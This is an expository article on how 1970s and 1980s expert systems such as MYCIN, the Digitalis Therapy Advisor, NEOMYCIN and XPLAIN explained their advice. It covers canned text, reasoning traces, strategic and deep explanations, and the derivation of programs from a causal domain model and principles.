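# Explaining Expert Systems from Domain Models and Principles

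## Expert systems and the questions their users ask

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice by applying knowledge that its builders encoded explicitly. Researchers began building them in the 1960s and 1970s for tasks such as working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound or choosing an antibiotic, and their use spread widely in the 1980s. The advice was often hard to explain, even though people had written the knowledge down, because the builders usually recorded what the program should do but left out why.

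William Swartout addressed this gap in his doctoral thesis at MIT, *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* (1981). He proposed stating the facts of a field separately from its general methods, having a second program derive the expert system from both, and recording the derivation so that it could be used to answer users' questions. He first tried the idea in XPLAIN. From 1985, he and colleagues at the University of Southern California developed it further in the Explainable Expert Systems framework. The requirements for the method depend on how an ordinary expert system works and what its users ask.

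### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) describe the two main parts of an expert system using their program MYCIN, which advised physicians on treating infections. The knowledge base stores facts and associations about the program's subject, and the inference engine draws conclusions from them. MYCIN's knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules, each with a premise (the "if" side) and an action or conclusion (the "then" side).

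Two invented rules about digitalis, a heart drug, show how an engine can chain rules together:

- Rule 1: if the patient's blood calcium is high, then the patient is unusually sensitive to digitalis.
- Rule 2: if the patient is unusually sensitive to digitalis, then the dose should be lower.

An engine that already has the calcium reading can run forwards, applying Rule 1 to infer the sensitivity and then Rule 2 to reach the lower dose. MYCIN mostly worked in the other direction, called backward chaining. The engine starts from a goal, here to find out whether the dose should be lower, and looks for a rule whose conclusion would settle this. It finds Rule 2, whose premise becomes the new goal. That leads to Rule 1, whose premise concerns calcium. No rule concludes anything about calcium, so the program asks the user whether the calcium is high. If the user answers yes, both rules apply and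 the dose is lowered.

Forward and backward chaining use the same logic, but the experience of using the program is different. A backward-chaining program gathers evidence as it goes, so the physician must answer a series of questions whose purpose is clear only to someone who can see the chain of rules behind them.

Many of the rules are also heuristics, methods that usually work but are not guaranteed to. Buchanan and Shortliffe compare two ways of opening a safe with three dials. Trying every combination will eventually succeed, while listening for the tumblers to drop is much faster but may fail. Few medical problems have a practical method that is guaranteed to work, so a medical program has to rely on heuristics, which can be wrong for an unusual patient.

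In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) argued that programs should explain themselves partly because a physician who can see the grounds of a rule has a chance of noticing that they do not hold for the patient in question. He also compared programs with human specialists, whom physicians ask whether they considered some factor or how much a particular finding mattered, and from whom they expect an answer. In the thesis, he inferred from this comparison that most physicians would "probably" reject a program that only collected data and printed a result. The conference paper of the same year omits "probably", though its argument still rests on the comparison and not on a survey of physicians.

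### Digitalis and the Digitalis Therapy Advisor

Swartout's test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a group of drugs that originally came from the foxglove plant. The drugs strengthen and steady the heartbeat. Physicians of the period prescribed them chiefly for congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too little blood and fluid collects in the lungs and limbs, and for certain irregular heart rhythms. Digoxin was the most used drug of the group in 1981 and remains in use. *Digoxin toxicity with therapeutic serum digoxin concentrations* (2025) reports about 75,000 current users in the Netherlands.

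Digitalis is difficult to dose safely. According to Swartout's thesis, the dose that poisons a patient is only about twice the dose that helps, whereas for aspirin the ratio is about twenty to one. Swartout cited studies from the 1970s that found toxic symptoms in as many as 20 percent of hospital patients on the drug, and death rates as high as 30 percent among those patients. Poisoning is also easy to misread, because some of the abnormal heart rhythms that too much digitalis produces look like those of a patient who is getting too little. A doctor may therefore raise the dose instead of withholding it.

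Nearly all of Swartout's examples involve the same dangerous effect of digitalis, an increase in *automaticity*. In a healthy heart, a small region called the sino-atrial node sets the pace. Swartout uses *automaticity* for the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over that job. This may save a patient whose node is damaged, but if several parts set the pace at once, the heart may fall into ventricular fibrillation, a disordered rhythm in which it no longer pumps effectively. High blood calcium, low blood potassium, damage to the heart muscle and a recent heart attack also increase automaticity, so a patient with any of these conditions is more sensitive to digitalis and should receive less of it. *Interaction between Chinese medicine and digoxin* (2023) ranks low potassium as the most important factor affecting digoxin toxicity.

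Stephen Pauker, Howard Silverman and Anthony Gorry built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor at MIT in the 1970s. The program prompted a physician for data about a patient and recommended a schedule of doses. It first checked for conditions that raise sensitivity to the drug, and reduced the dose if it found any. After the patient took the drug, the physician reported its good and bad effects, and the program revised its recommendation. The builders wrote its knowledge as procedures, which are lists of steps with conditions attached, rather than as separate rules for an inference engine to chain. Swartout later revised the program and gave it a first, limited ability to describe its own steps in English.

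### What users asked in 1979

In the spring of 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows (qualified doctors in specialist training) to run the Advisor and say aloud any question that occurred to them. He sat with them, answered as best he could, and had the sessions tape-recorded and transcribed. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) sorted the questions into three kinds.

Some questions were about the program's methods. One participant, who had expected a higher figure, asked, "How do you calculate your body store goal?" The body store is the amount of digitalis in the patient's body, and the program aims for a particular amount. To answer, a program must be able to put its own procedure into English, which the Advisor could already do.

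Others asked for reasons. One participant, reading the recommendations, asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, and that surgery, even when it does not involve the heart, can make a patient more sensitive to digitalis. The Advisor could not have given this answer, because its code contained the reduction but not the medical fact that justified it.

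The remaining kind of question came from confusion about what words meant. The Advisor asked whether the patient's renal function was stable or unstable. The participant had a patient whose kidneys worked poorly but were getting no worse, and asked whether "stable" covered a condition that was stable but abnormal. Swartout said it did. The point has some medical importance, since much of the digitalis in the body leaves through the kidneys. To resolve such a confusion by itself, a program would need to represent how the user's understanding of a term might differ from the meaning built into the program, and Swartout left this problem out of XPLAIN. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report on the later framework, points out that novices ask about terms because they cannot otherwise follow the program or answer its questions, while experts ask to check that the program uses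 a word as they do.

Swartout called the trials informal and did not formally analyze the transcripts. The trials are good evidence that medically trained people ask all three kinds of question, but they don't show how often people ask each. The setting may also have affected the questions, because participants were talking to a person who knew the program well and could reply to a half-formed query. They might have asked fewer or different questions if they had had to type them into a terminal. But the requests for reasons probably weren't just a product of the setting, since a doctor who is about to change a patient's dose on a program's advice has an obvious interest in knowing why.

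### Description, justification and fidelity

A *description* answers a question about methods by stating what a system does or did. A *justification* answers a question about reasons by explaining why that behavior is reasonable, given the facts and principles of the field.

The Advisor, for example, set a reduction factor of 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium was above 10 or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously. Otherwise it set the factor to 1.00, which meant no reduction on account of calcium. A description of one consultation might state that the program set the factor to 0.75 because the calcium level was above 10. That description is accurate, and a physician could check it against the patient's chart, but it does not explain what calcium has to do with digitalis. The justification is that high calcium and digitalis both increase automaticity and together may bring on ventricular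 fibrillation, so a patient with high calcium should receive less of the drug.

The Advisor could calculate the right dose without the word "automaticity" appearing anywhere in the program. Swartout compared this to a cook who can follow a recipe and produce a good cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The programmers needed the medical reason to decide what the code should do, but the code ran correctly without it, so they had no practical need to record the reason.

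Whether an explanation describes or justifies, it can also fail by misrepresenting how the system reached its recommendation. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) put *fidelity* first among their requirements, which means that an explanation must accurately reflect the knowledge and reasoning that the system used. Suppose that a programmer removes the calcium check from the Advisor, and the program now reduces a patient's dose because of low potassium alone. If the screen still shows the physician the sentence about calcium and automaticity, the explanation lacks fidelity, because the pharmacology is sound but played no part in the recommendation.

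An explanation can be faithful to the program even if the program's medicine is wrong. The Advisor reduced the dose for patients receiving intravenous calcium, and later work has made the danger of that combination less certain. *Management of hyperkalemia in the acutely ill patient* (2019) reports that calcium worsened digoxin poisoning in animals only at concentrations beyond the physiological range, and that human studies found no link with deaths or life-threatening rhythms. *Management of hyperkalemia* (2025) still advises caution with intravenous calcium in patients on digitalis. Both reviews cover emergency treatment of high potassium rather than routine dosing, so they do not show that the Advisor's rule was wrong. A physician who reads that the program counts calcium as adding to the effect of digitalis can ask whether that is still believed and whether it applies to the patient,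 whereas "factor set to 0.75" gives the physician only a number to dispute.

### Canned text

The simplest way to make a program explain itself is to write the explanations in advance. The programmer attaches a passage of English to each part of the finished program, and the computer displays the passage for whichever part is running when the user asks what is going on. Programmers call this *canned text*. Error messages are the most familiar example. A program for treating adults might print a refusal when someone enters an infant's age.

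Canned text is attractive because it can contain anything its writer knows. A programmer who understands why calcium matters can type in two sentences about automaticity, and the program will display a justification it could not have generated from its code. This may be enough for a small program with few users.

Canned text can become wrong when the program changes, because nothing forces a programmer who alters the code to alter the text too. A programmer who changes the calcium factor from 0.75 to 0.80, or deletes the check as in the example above, may forget to update the sentence that goes with it. The program will then run without an error and display an explanation of something it no longer does. Moore and Paris therefore rule out canned text and templates (prewritten sentences with blanks to fill in) wherever fidelity matters. They argue that nobody can guarantee that prewritten text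 still matches a system's behaviour as the system evolves, so the explanation facility has to build its text from the same knowledge that the system uses to solve problems.

Canned text also requires its writer to foresee every question, which Swartout considered nearly impossible for a large system. For example, four sensitizing conditions, each present or absent, already give sixteen kinds of patient, and users may also ask about kidney function, an earlier dose or what the previous explanation meant.

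Finally, the program has no model of what its text means. It stores the passage about calcium as a string of characters like any other. A human teacher who had just explained the calcium question would answer the potassium question by saying that low potassium has the same effect, and would give a fuller account to a student than to a cardiologist. The program cannot detect that the two passages rest on the same mechanism, so it displays the second in full to both the student and the cardiologist, unless a programmer has foreseen that exact sequence of questions and written a shorter passage for it.

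## What rules and traces can explain, and what they leave out

Canned text goes wrong because it is separate from the program it describes. The obvious alternative is to produce explanations from the program's own rules or code, together with an *execution trace*, the record of the steps it took on one case. MYCIN and the old Digitalis Therapy Advisor both worked this way. They could answer many questions about their methods, but very few about the reasons for them.

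### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN could translate its rules into English because its builders had made them all from a small set of functions. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes a library of 60, including one that tests whether an attribute has a given value and one that records a conclusion. Each function had a template with blanks, which MYCIN filled in from the rule. These templates were much smaller than the prewritten sentences that Moore and Paris ruled out. Each one translated a single function, so the English changed whenever somebody edited the rule, and a new rule needed no new text.

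MYCIN also kept a *history tree* of each consultation. Each node was a goal, such as identifying an organism, and recorded whether MYCIN had pursued it by asking the user, trying rules, or both. For each rule tried, the tree showed whether it had succeeded or why it had failed. When a rule's premise raised a new goal, MYCIN placed that goal beneath the one the rule was meant to serve.

Suppose MYCIN is trying to identify an organism from a patient's blood. Rule 003 can supply the identity, but it needs the organism's category, a broader grouping. Rule 037 can supply the category, but that requires knowing whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. No rule determines that, so MYCIN asks the physician in question 15 of the consultation.

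If the physician types WHY instead of answering, MYCIN looks one step up the tree and prints the rule that uses the answer and the goal that the rule serves, which here is to find the organism's category. It lists the clauses of Rule 037 that it has already established: the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then states that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, which is not yet established, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The .8 is a *certainty factor*, a number for how strongly one should believe the conclusion if the premise is definitely true.

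If the user enters WHY a second time, MYCIN explains the goal in its first reply. It moves up to Rule 003 and prints that it is trying to determine the category so that it can find the identity. Each additional WHY moves higher up the chain, which ends at the program's overall goal of choosing a treatment.

With HOW, the physician can go down the tree by asking how MYCIN established any numbered statement in a reply. For the organism's response to oxygen, MYCIN cites Rule 027, which gave a certainty of .8 that the organism can live with or without oxygen and .2 that it cannot tolerate oxygen. For the staining result, MYCIN answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question. A physician who had typed the wrong result could discover the mistake from this answer.

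After the consultation, users could type questions in English, which MYCIN matched against about 50 patterns and a dictionary of about 1,400 words. It could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN found the one rule that could have led to that conclusion and reported that the rule required a spherical organism, while this one was a rod. The method was limited even for simple facts, since a user who wanted to know whether two organisms had the same identity had to ask about each one and compare the answers.

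A greater limit was that MYCIN gave WHY only one meaning. Clancey (1983) explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that MYCIN interpreted WHY as asking which rule contains the current goal and what goal that rule draws a conclusion about. A physician who types WHY might instead want to know what hospitals have to do with the category of an organism, or why MYCIN is asking the question now and not earlier. Randall Davis, who wrote the explanation facility, pointed out in 1976 that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer such questions.

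Another of Clancey's examples shows how odd a faithful answer can look. MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. When the user asks WHY, MYCIN shows a rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings up a rule that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids, drugs that weaken the immune response. Only the third WHY reaches the infection, through a rule that links steroids to certain bacteria. The user then answers no to the original question, and MYCIN concludes, without asking, that the patient has had no steroids.

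The first two rules seem meant to reduce the number of questions MYCIN asks. MYCIN has others of the same form, such as one for inferring that a patient who has never had surgery has never had heart surgery. But in the printout, the first two look the same as the medical rule that follows, so a physician has to work out why a program would infer a prescription from the state of someone's immune system.

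### Translating a program's own code

The Digitalis Advisor had procedures instead of rules, so its explanation routines translated procedures. *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations* (Swartout, 1977) describes how these routines could explain a method in general or report what the program had done in a particular session. The Advisor was written in OWL, an English-based programming language, which helped with the translation.

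For the calcium check, the general explanation follows the code line by line. For patients who meet the calcium condition, the Advisor prints "I set the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75". It then prints that it adds hypercalcemia (high blood calcium) to the "reasons of reduction". For everyone else, it removes hypercalcemia from those reasons and cancels the reduction. Phrases like "reasons of reduction" are awkward because they are the names of variables in the program.

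This method avoids the worst fault of canned text, because any change to the calcium check also changes its explanation. Swartout grants that the method is simple and guarantees this consistency. But it requires the programmer to organize the program in a way a physician can follow and to choose names a physician would recognize, because a variable called F3 would appear in the explanation as F3.

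Even with sensible names, the results could be hard to read. The Advisor also checked for myxedema, or severe thyroid deficiency. For a patient who had it, the trace contained these steps, reworded here except for the labels in quotation marks.

| Step | What the trace reports | What the step is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user answered that myxedema was present | Collecting a finding |
| 2.1 | Myxedema joined the "present and correctable conditions" | Record keeping |
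| 2.2 | Myxedema left the "degradable conditions" | Record keeping |
| 2.3 | The factor of reduction due to myxedema, until then undetermined, became 0.67 | Lowering the dose |
| 2.4 | Myxedema joined the "reasons of reduction" | Record keeping |

The program needed the record-keeping steps to recall the patient's sensitivities later, something a physician would do without thinking. But the explanation routines could not distinguish medical steps from clerical ones, so they reported both in the same way. A physician might well read the removal of myxedema from the "degradable conditions" as a statement about the patient's thyroid, when it is only a change to a list.

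The trace also gives no overview. No line directly states the most important result, that the program recommended less digitalis, so the reader has to infer it from the value 0.67.

The trace contains no reason why a patient with myxedema should get less of the drug. When the Advisor asked for a value, the user could ask "why?", but the reply was much like MYCIN's. If the user questioned the request for a calcium level, the Advisor replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that checking sensitivities was one step in this, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. This reply shows where the question arises in the program but doesn't connect calcium with the heart.

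Some of these faults are easier to fix than others. A programmer could mark the clerical steps so the routines skip them, and could add a rule for reporting changes of dose first. But better translation won't supply the missing reason, because the code contains nothing about automaticity.

### The tetracycline rule

Clancey ran into the same problem with GUIDON, a program he built to tutor medical students from MYCIN's rules. He had expected to rely on MYCIN's existing explanation facility. In *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, the 1981 technical report that preceded the 1983 article, he called it "completely surprising" how little that facility could do for a student.

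His best-known example is a rule about tetracycline, an antibiotic: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule is correct as far as MYCIN needs it to be, and WHY and HOW can report every use of it. A student who reads it still has no idea what is wrong with the drug. Clancey fills in the steps between the premise and the conclusion:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
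2. Through a process called chelation, the drug settles in the child's growing bones.
3. The child's permanent teeth become discoloured.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
5. The physician should therefore not give the drug.

MYCIN's tetracycline rule contains only the child's age and the prohibition. The justification it leaves out is partly causal and partly social. Chemistry accounts for the stained teeth, but the objection to the drug depends on people not wanting blackened teeth.

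Clancey doubts that the experts who supplied the rules had gone through these steps and then left them out. Physicians often could not explain why a rule they believed and followed was correct, or explained it so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally took. The steps are the same for every child, so nobody has to go through them each time. The companion chapter *Additional Knowledge Structures* describes a more deliberate omission. MYCIN's builders often knew that a process ran from A through B, C and D to E, but wrote a rule that went straight from A to E. They left out the finer steps when these would neither improve the program's treatment advice nor make it easier for clinicians to understand.

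Leaving out the reason for a rule was sensible for routine cases, but it causes problems in unusual ones. Suppose a six-year-old has an infection that may be fatal, and tetracycline is the drug most likely to stop it. A physician who knows that the rule against giving young children tetracycline protects their teeth can decide that treating the infection matters more and break the rule. Without that reason, the physician can't tell whether the drug would stain the child's teeth or do something as serious as cause cardiac arrest.

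The age limit is just as hard to adjust without knowing the reason for it. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, a review of explanation facilities, quotes the same rule with a limit of seven years, while Clancey gives eight. A reader cannot tell from the rule which is right, because the limit makes sense only in relation to growing teeth and bones, which neither version mentions.

Once an explanation includes the reasons for a rule, it is hard to know how many to give. Clancey's chain leaves out how chelation happens and which molecules take part, and anyone who keeps expanding it will soon reach the theory of chemical bonding. He thinks most people are satisfied much earlier, once the explanation reaches something familiar. "The drug discolours children's teeth" is familiar because most of MYCIN's rules against giving an antibiotic refer to some undesirable change in the body. A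 good explanation of a rule may therefore need to become more general as well as more detailed.

Clancey even allows a teacher to use a false justification. Medical students learned to think of bacteria "eating glucose". Biologists have discredited this account, but it still helps students remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord points to bacterial meningitis. That may be enough for a student preparing for an examination, but a false explanation is dangerous for a physician deciding whether a rule fits an unusual patient, because the physician will reason from the explanation and not just recall the rule.

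Many rules need only a short justification. Clancey found that some of MYCIN's rules identify a thing by its properties, some rest on definitions and some on common knowledge, such as the rule that a male patient is not pregnant. An explanation can simply point out that such a rule is a definition or an everyday fact. Causal rules need a longer justification.

### How the order of clauses hides a strategy

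Clancey calls the knowledge that justifies a rule *support*. He found two other kinds of knowledge that were implicit in MYCIN's rules. *Structure* is the way the field organizes its concepts, for example by classing bacterial meningitis as a kind of meningitis, or by dividing the organisms that cause it into common and unusual ones. *Strategy* is the plan for choosing which goals and hypotheses to take up first.

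He shows all of them at work in Rule 543, which can be paraphrased as follows. If

1. the patient needs treatment for meningitis,
2. the only evidence is circumstantial,
3. the infection is bacterial, and
4. the patient is taking corticosteroids,

then the cause may be *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (.1).

This rule leaves out its support, structure and strategy. The support is that steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body. The structure includes the facts that all three organisms are gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis, and that steroid use is one of several conditions that make someone a compromised host. The strategy is to look for such conditions because they widen the range of diagnoses worth considering.

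The order of the clauses also encodes strategy. Logically, four conditions joined by "and" can come in any order, but MYCIN's inference engine takes them from first to last and turns each into a goal. With meningitis in clause 1 and bacteria in clause 3, the program determines whether the patient has meningitis before it investigates which type. In the reverse order, MYCIN would start investigating the type of a disease that the patient might not have. The rule's author has in effect told the program to work from general diseases to specific ones, but that instruction isn't written down anywhere, so MYCIN can't explain the order it follows.

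Clancey confirmed the pattern by listing the order in which MYCIN settled its main goals. It first determined whether there was an infection, then whether the infection was meningitis or one of two other conditions, and later whether the meningitis was bacterial and which bacteria to treat for. This is a recognizable diagnostic strategy, but it existed only in the order of the clauses in MYCIN's rules.

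In another rule, the clause before "the patient is an alcoholic" requires the patient to be over 17. This clause stops the program from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic, and the age is not used as evidence about the infection. The clause rests on an assumption about society that, as Clancey points out, is not true by definition.

The order of the *rules* also has no medical significance. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflect when each rule was entered. It may ask about alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. A student following the trace cannot tell which sequences of questions reflect medical judgement and which result from the numbering.

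Clancey tested whether a program could recover some of the support for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. The program set aside the clauses that only screened out needless questions or gave the context, which left a single piece of evidence in most rules. It then related that evidence to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to one form of meningitis, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. This explains more than the rule alone, but the program needed information beyond the rules. Clancey had to specify which clauses were for screening and how each finding bore on infection.

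Clancey argues against building the causal steps into the diagnostic rules. A physician usually cannot observe how an organism entered the body, and often infers the route from the diagnosis. A program that had to establish each causal step before going on would keep setting goals it could not meet. Experts use causal knowledge to check a diagnosis and explain surprises, and otherwise go straight from findings to conclusions. He concludes that builders must store support alongside the diagnostic rules, where it partly repeats them, but can move strategy and structure out of the rules and represent them separately.

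### NEOMYCIN's general strategy

*NEOMYCIN* describes a system in which Clancey and Letsinger separated out the strategy and structure. They reorganized and extended MYCIN's knowledge so that the way to make a diagnosis was separate from the facts about diseases. Clancey reports that finding out what the rules' clauses were for took many hours with the people who originally wrote them.

NEOMYCIN's strategy consists of *tasks*, such as testing a hypothesis, and *metarules*, which are general rules for carrying out a task. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) reports 30 tasks and 74 metarules, none of which mentions medicine. One metarule is to pursue unusual causes if there are any. When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up unusual causes in its disease knowledge and finds gram-negative rods, among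 others. For a different disease, the same metarule would retrieve different organisms.

Davis had already added metarules to MYCIN, but they were tied to particular diseases. For a pelvic abscess, for example, one metarule put rules about Enterobacteriaceae before rules about gram-positive rods. The principle behind this order is to consider common causes first. Because the metarule contained only the names of the organisms, the program could apply the principle but not state it, and would have needed a new metarule for every other infection.

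Because NEOMYCIN's principles were explicit, it could use them to explain its behavior. In one consultation, the patient, Mary, is 42 and has had a headache for ten days, along with a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN asks how severe the headache is, and the user types WHY. The reply begins, "We are trying to characterize the data just obtained and develop the differential" (the list of diagnoses under consideration). It adds that severity is a characterizing feature of headache.

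The user can also ask for an abstract version. This keeps the first sentence but replaces the one about headaches with a general statement that the program can request data characterizing the finding it is considering. A student could apply that statement to a cough or a rash.

As in MYCIN, each repeated WHY gets a higher-level reason, but the reasons are now parts of a diagnostic plan. NEOMYCIN next replies that it is thoroughly considering recent findings, and that Mary's headache is a new finding. Asked WHY again, it replies that it is gathering the chief complaint and the major problems. Later, when it asks whether Mary has been in hospital recently, it explains that it is completing its information by looking generally into her medical history. MYCIN would have explained either question with a rule about a particular organism or condition.

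One task can also produce different explanations at different points. NEOMYCIN explains that it is asking about fever because it is testing for an infection, and fever is strongly associated with infection. Ten questions later, it explains that it is asking whether a biopsy has ever shown granulomas, small clusters of inflamed tissue, because it is testing for tuberculosis and granulomas make tuberculosis more likely. Both questions come from the same task but from different metarules, the first based on a strong association and the second on moderate evidence.

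These replies answer the questions about order that MYCIN could not, but they don't justify the medical knowledge the program uses. NEOMYCIN's reply about fever states only an association, which may be enough for a doctor, who already knows why infections cause fever. The same kind of explanation for a rule against giving tetracycline to young children would still omit the reason for the rule, which is that the drug can discolor developing teeth.

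The replies also do not justify the strategy itself. Hasling and colleagues list the order of the metarules, and the reasons for them, as things the program might explain in future. They also had to rewrite some low-level functions as tasks and metarules before NEOMYCIN could explain the behaviour those functions produced. Their only evidence on whether the explanations helped anyone is that people in trials needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate the strategy. This is plausible, though they give no figures, and it suggests that strategic explanations would be least useful to the beginners Clancey wanted to teach.

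### Trace, strategic and deep explanations

Southwick sorts explanations of reasoning into three kinds by the knowledge they require. He illustrates them with an imaginary program for diagnosing cars, which has concluded that a clogged fuel filter made the engine die.

A *reasoning trace explanation* reports the steps that led to the conclusion. For example, the driver told the program that the engine spluttered, and the program has a rule that a spluttering engine may have a faulty filter. MYCIN's WHY and HOW produce such explanations, as do the translations of the old Digitalis Advisor.

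A *strategic explanation* gives the plan behind those steps. In Southwick's example, the engine has three subsystems to check, and the program began with the fuel system because the symptoms pointed there. NEOMYCIN contributed this kind of explanation, though it could also state the plan in general terms, while Southwick's example is about a particular machine.

A *deep explanation* justifies the conclusion from a model of how things work. For example, a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine fails. The stained teeth in Clancey's example and automaticity in Swartout's belong to the same kind of explanation.

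Southwick also puts the distinction in symbols. Suppose a program has the rules P → R and R → S, and concludes S from P. A trace explanation lists those two rules. A strategic explanation gives the reason for trying P → R first, which might be just a convention of working from left to right. A deep explanation supports P → R with two further rules, P → P′ and P′ → R, which may come from a separate database. A deep explanation is therefore another, more detailed chain of rules, and someone could ask the same question about P → P′, so Clancey's problem of where to stop remains.

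Southwick derives his three kinds of explanation from Clancey's strategy, structure and support, but the two sets correspond less closely than he suggests. He matches structure with trace explanations, but MYCIN produced traces with very little explicit structure. Clancey notes that its knowledge base nowhere states that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Structure matters more to NEOMYCIN, which could not pursue unusual causes without information about which ones are unusual.

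His judgement of practice in 1991 is easier to accept. He reports that many commercial tools for building expert systems still offered only small variations on WHY and HOW, a result he sums up as "shallow rules give shallow explanations." The tools' makers had designed them to work in any field and left no place for the extra knowledge that better explanations need.

With the trace, a mechanic can check whether the engine really did splutter. The strategic explanation shows that the program started with the fuel system, so the mechanic may have reason to look at other systems. The deep explanation suggests a direct test of whether petrol is reaching the carburettor. If it is, the diagnosis is probably wrong, even if the engine did splutter as the rule requires.

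Yet the program can reach its diagnosis without any information about what a fuel filter does. A programmer could attach the sentence about petrol to the rule, but that would again be canned text.

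## How a program is derived from a domain model and principles

In XPLAIN, a second program, the program writer, produces the advisor's code, and to do so it needs the medical reasons that the old Advisor ran without. It can produce a check for high calcium only after finding, among its stored facts, that calcium and digitalis can cause the same dangerous heart rhythm.

Swartout divides XPLAIN into five parts:

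- The *domain model* holds the descriptive facts, here mostly about what causes what in a patient taking digitalis.
- The *domain principles* hold general methods of treatment, with variables in place of particular drugs and findings.
- The *program writer* combines the two into a working advisor.
- The *refinement structure*, XPLAIN's design record, is the tree of goals that the program writer leaves behind.
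- The *English generator* answers users' questions from the design record and the step that the advisor is carrying out at the time.

Someone building an advisor for another medical field would replace the domain model and the principles but should be able to keep the program writer and the generator. Swartout compares the split between facts and methods to medical school, where students spend two years learning facts about the body and then two years on the wards watching experienced people treat patients. After only the first two years, a student knows that digitalis can cause ventricular fibrillation but not what to do about it.

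The program writer finishes before any patient is involved. Swartout explains in his thesis that this let him keep the interpreter that runs the finished advisor quite simple, because the slow and complicated operations were already done. NEOMYCIN, by contrast, combined its general methods with medical facts during the consultation.

### The causal model and the toxicity principle

A simplified fragment of the domain model contains these causal links:

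- Increased digitalis causes decreased conduction of electrical signals in the heart, which causes sinus bradycardia, a slow heartbeat.
- Increased digitalis causes increased automaticity.
- Increased serum calcium (calcium in the blood) causes increased automaticity.
- Decreased serum potassium causes increased automaticity.
- Increased automaticity may cause a change to ventricular fibrillation, which the model marks as dangerous.

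The links have no numerical strengths. Swartout could have added them, as the builders of an earlier medical program called CASNET had done, but most of the reasoning about digitalis did not need them. When the advisor needs a number, such as the level at which potassium counts as low, the program writer prompts the builder for it.

The model also records how two causes of the same state interact. Each causal link is an object to which a builder can attach further facts, such as that the links from calcium and potassium to automaticity are *causally additive*. Swartout's thesis counts two causes as at least additive if together they produce more of the effect, or make it more likely, than either does alone. Swartout's 1983 article is stricter and requires the combined effect to be at least as great as the sum of the separate effects. The difference doesn't change the code, because the program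 writer only checks for the label, but it matters to a builder deciding whether a pair of causes deserves the label.

The principle for anticipating toxicity expresses a common-sense idea. If something makes a drug's harmful effects worse, and the patient has it, the patient should get less of the drug. The principle has three parts, with the variables in italics:

- **Goal:** anticipate the toxicity of a *drug*.
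- **Domain rationale:** a *finding* causes a *dangerous deviation*, and an increased level of the *drug* also causes that *dangerous deviation*.
- **Prototype method:** if the *finding* exists, reduce the dose of the *drug*; otherwise, maintain the dose.

XPLAIN arranges its concepts in a hierarchy of kinds, and a variable can match any concept at or below its place in the hierarchy. Increased calcium and decreased potassium are kinds of finding, so either can fill the *finding* variable. Digitalis is a kind of drug, so it can fill the *drug* variable.

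### Matching the principle against the model

The program writer starts with the goal "anticipate digitalis toxicity". The goal has one input, the dose of digitalis, and one output, an adjusted dose. It doesn't mention calcium, potassium or the heart. This goal matches the goal of the toxicity principle, with digitalis as the drug.

The program writer next searches the domain model for every set of facts that fits the domain rationale. It finds two matches, because high calcium and low potassium each lead to ventricular fibrillation through increased automaticity, as digitalis does. It finds none on the path from digitalis to a slow heartbeat, because no other finding in the fragment leads into that path.

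A match must also pass three tests that would be hard to write into the pattern itself:

1. The finding must not be the increased level of the drug. Otherwise digitalis would qualify as a factor that makes digitalis more dangerous.
2. The finding must differ from those in earlier matches. One finding may cause several dangerous deviations, but a single one is reason enough to check for it, and the program needs only one check.
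3. The effects of the finding and the drug must be at least additive at the point where their causal chains meet, which here is increased automaticity.

If no match passes, the program writer rejects the principle. The domain rationale therefore determines whether the principle applies and, if it does, what the advisor has to check.

For each successful match, the program writer *instantiates* the prototype method by copying it and replacing the variables with whatever they matched.

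| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Digitalis | Digitalis |
| Finding | Increased serum calcium | Decreased serum potassium |
| Dangerous deviation | Change to ventricular fibrillation | Change to ventricular fibrillation |
| Instantiated procedure | If serum calcium is increased, reduce the dose of digitalis; otherwise, maintain it | If serum potassium is decreased, reduce the dose of digitalis; otherwise, maintain it |

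The model in Swartout's thesis gives a third match, for cardiomyopathy (damage to the heart muscle), which his diagrams leave out to save space. The program writer stores the variables' values and the whole causal path behind each match because the English generator needs them later.

### From goals to built-in operations

The two procedures can't run yet. "Reduce the dose of digitalis" is still a goal, and the program writer has to turn it into something a computer can carry out. Swartout calls this *refining* a goal. The result is a tree in which each goal sits beneath the more general goal it serves:

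- Administer digitalis
  - Anticipate digitalis toxicity
    - If serum calcium is increased, reduce the dose; otherwise, maintain it
      - Determine whether calcium is increased: compare its level with a threshold
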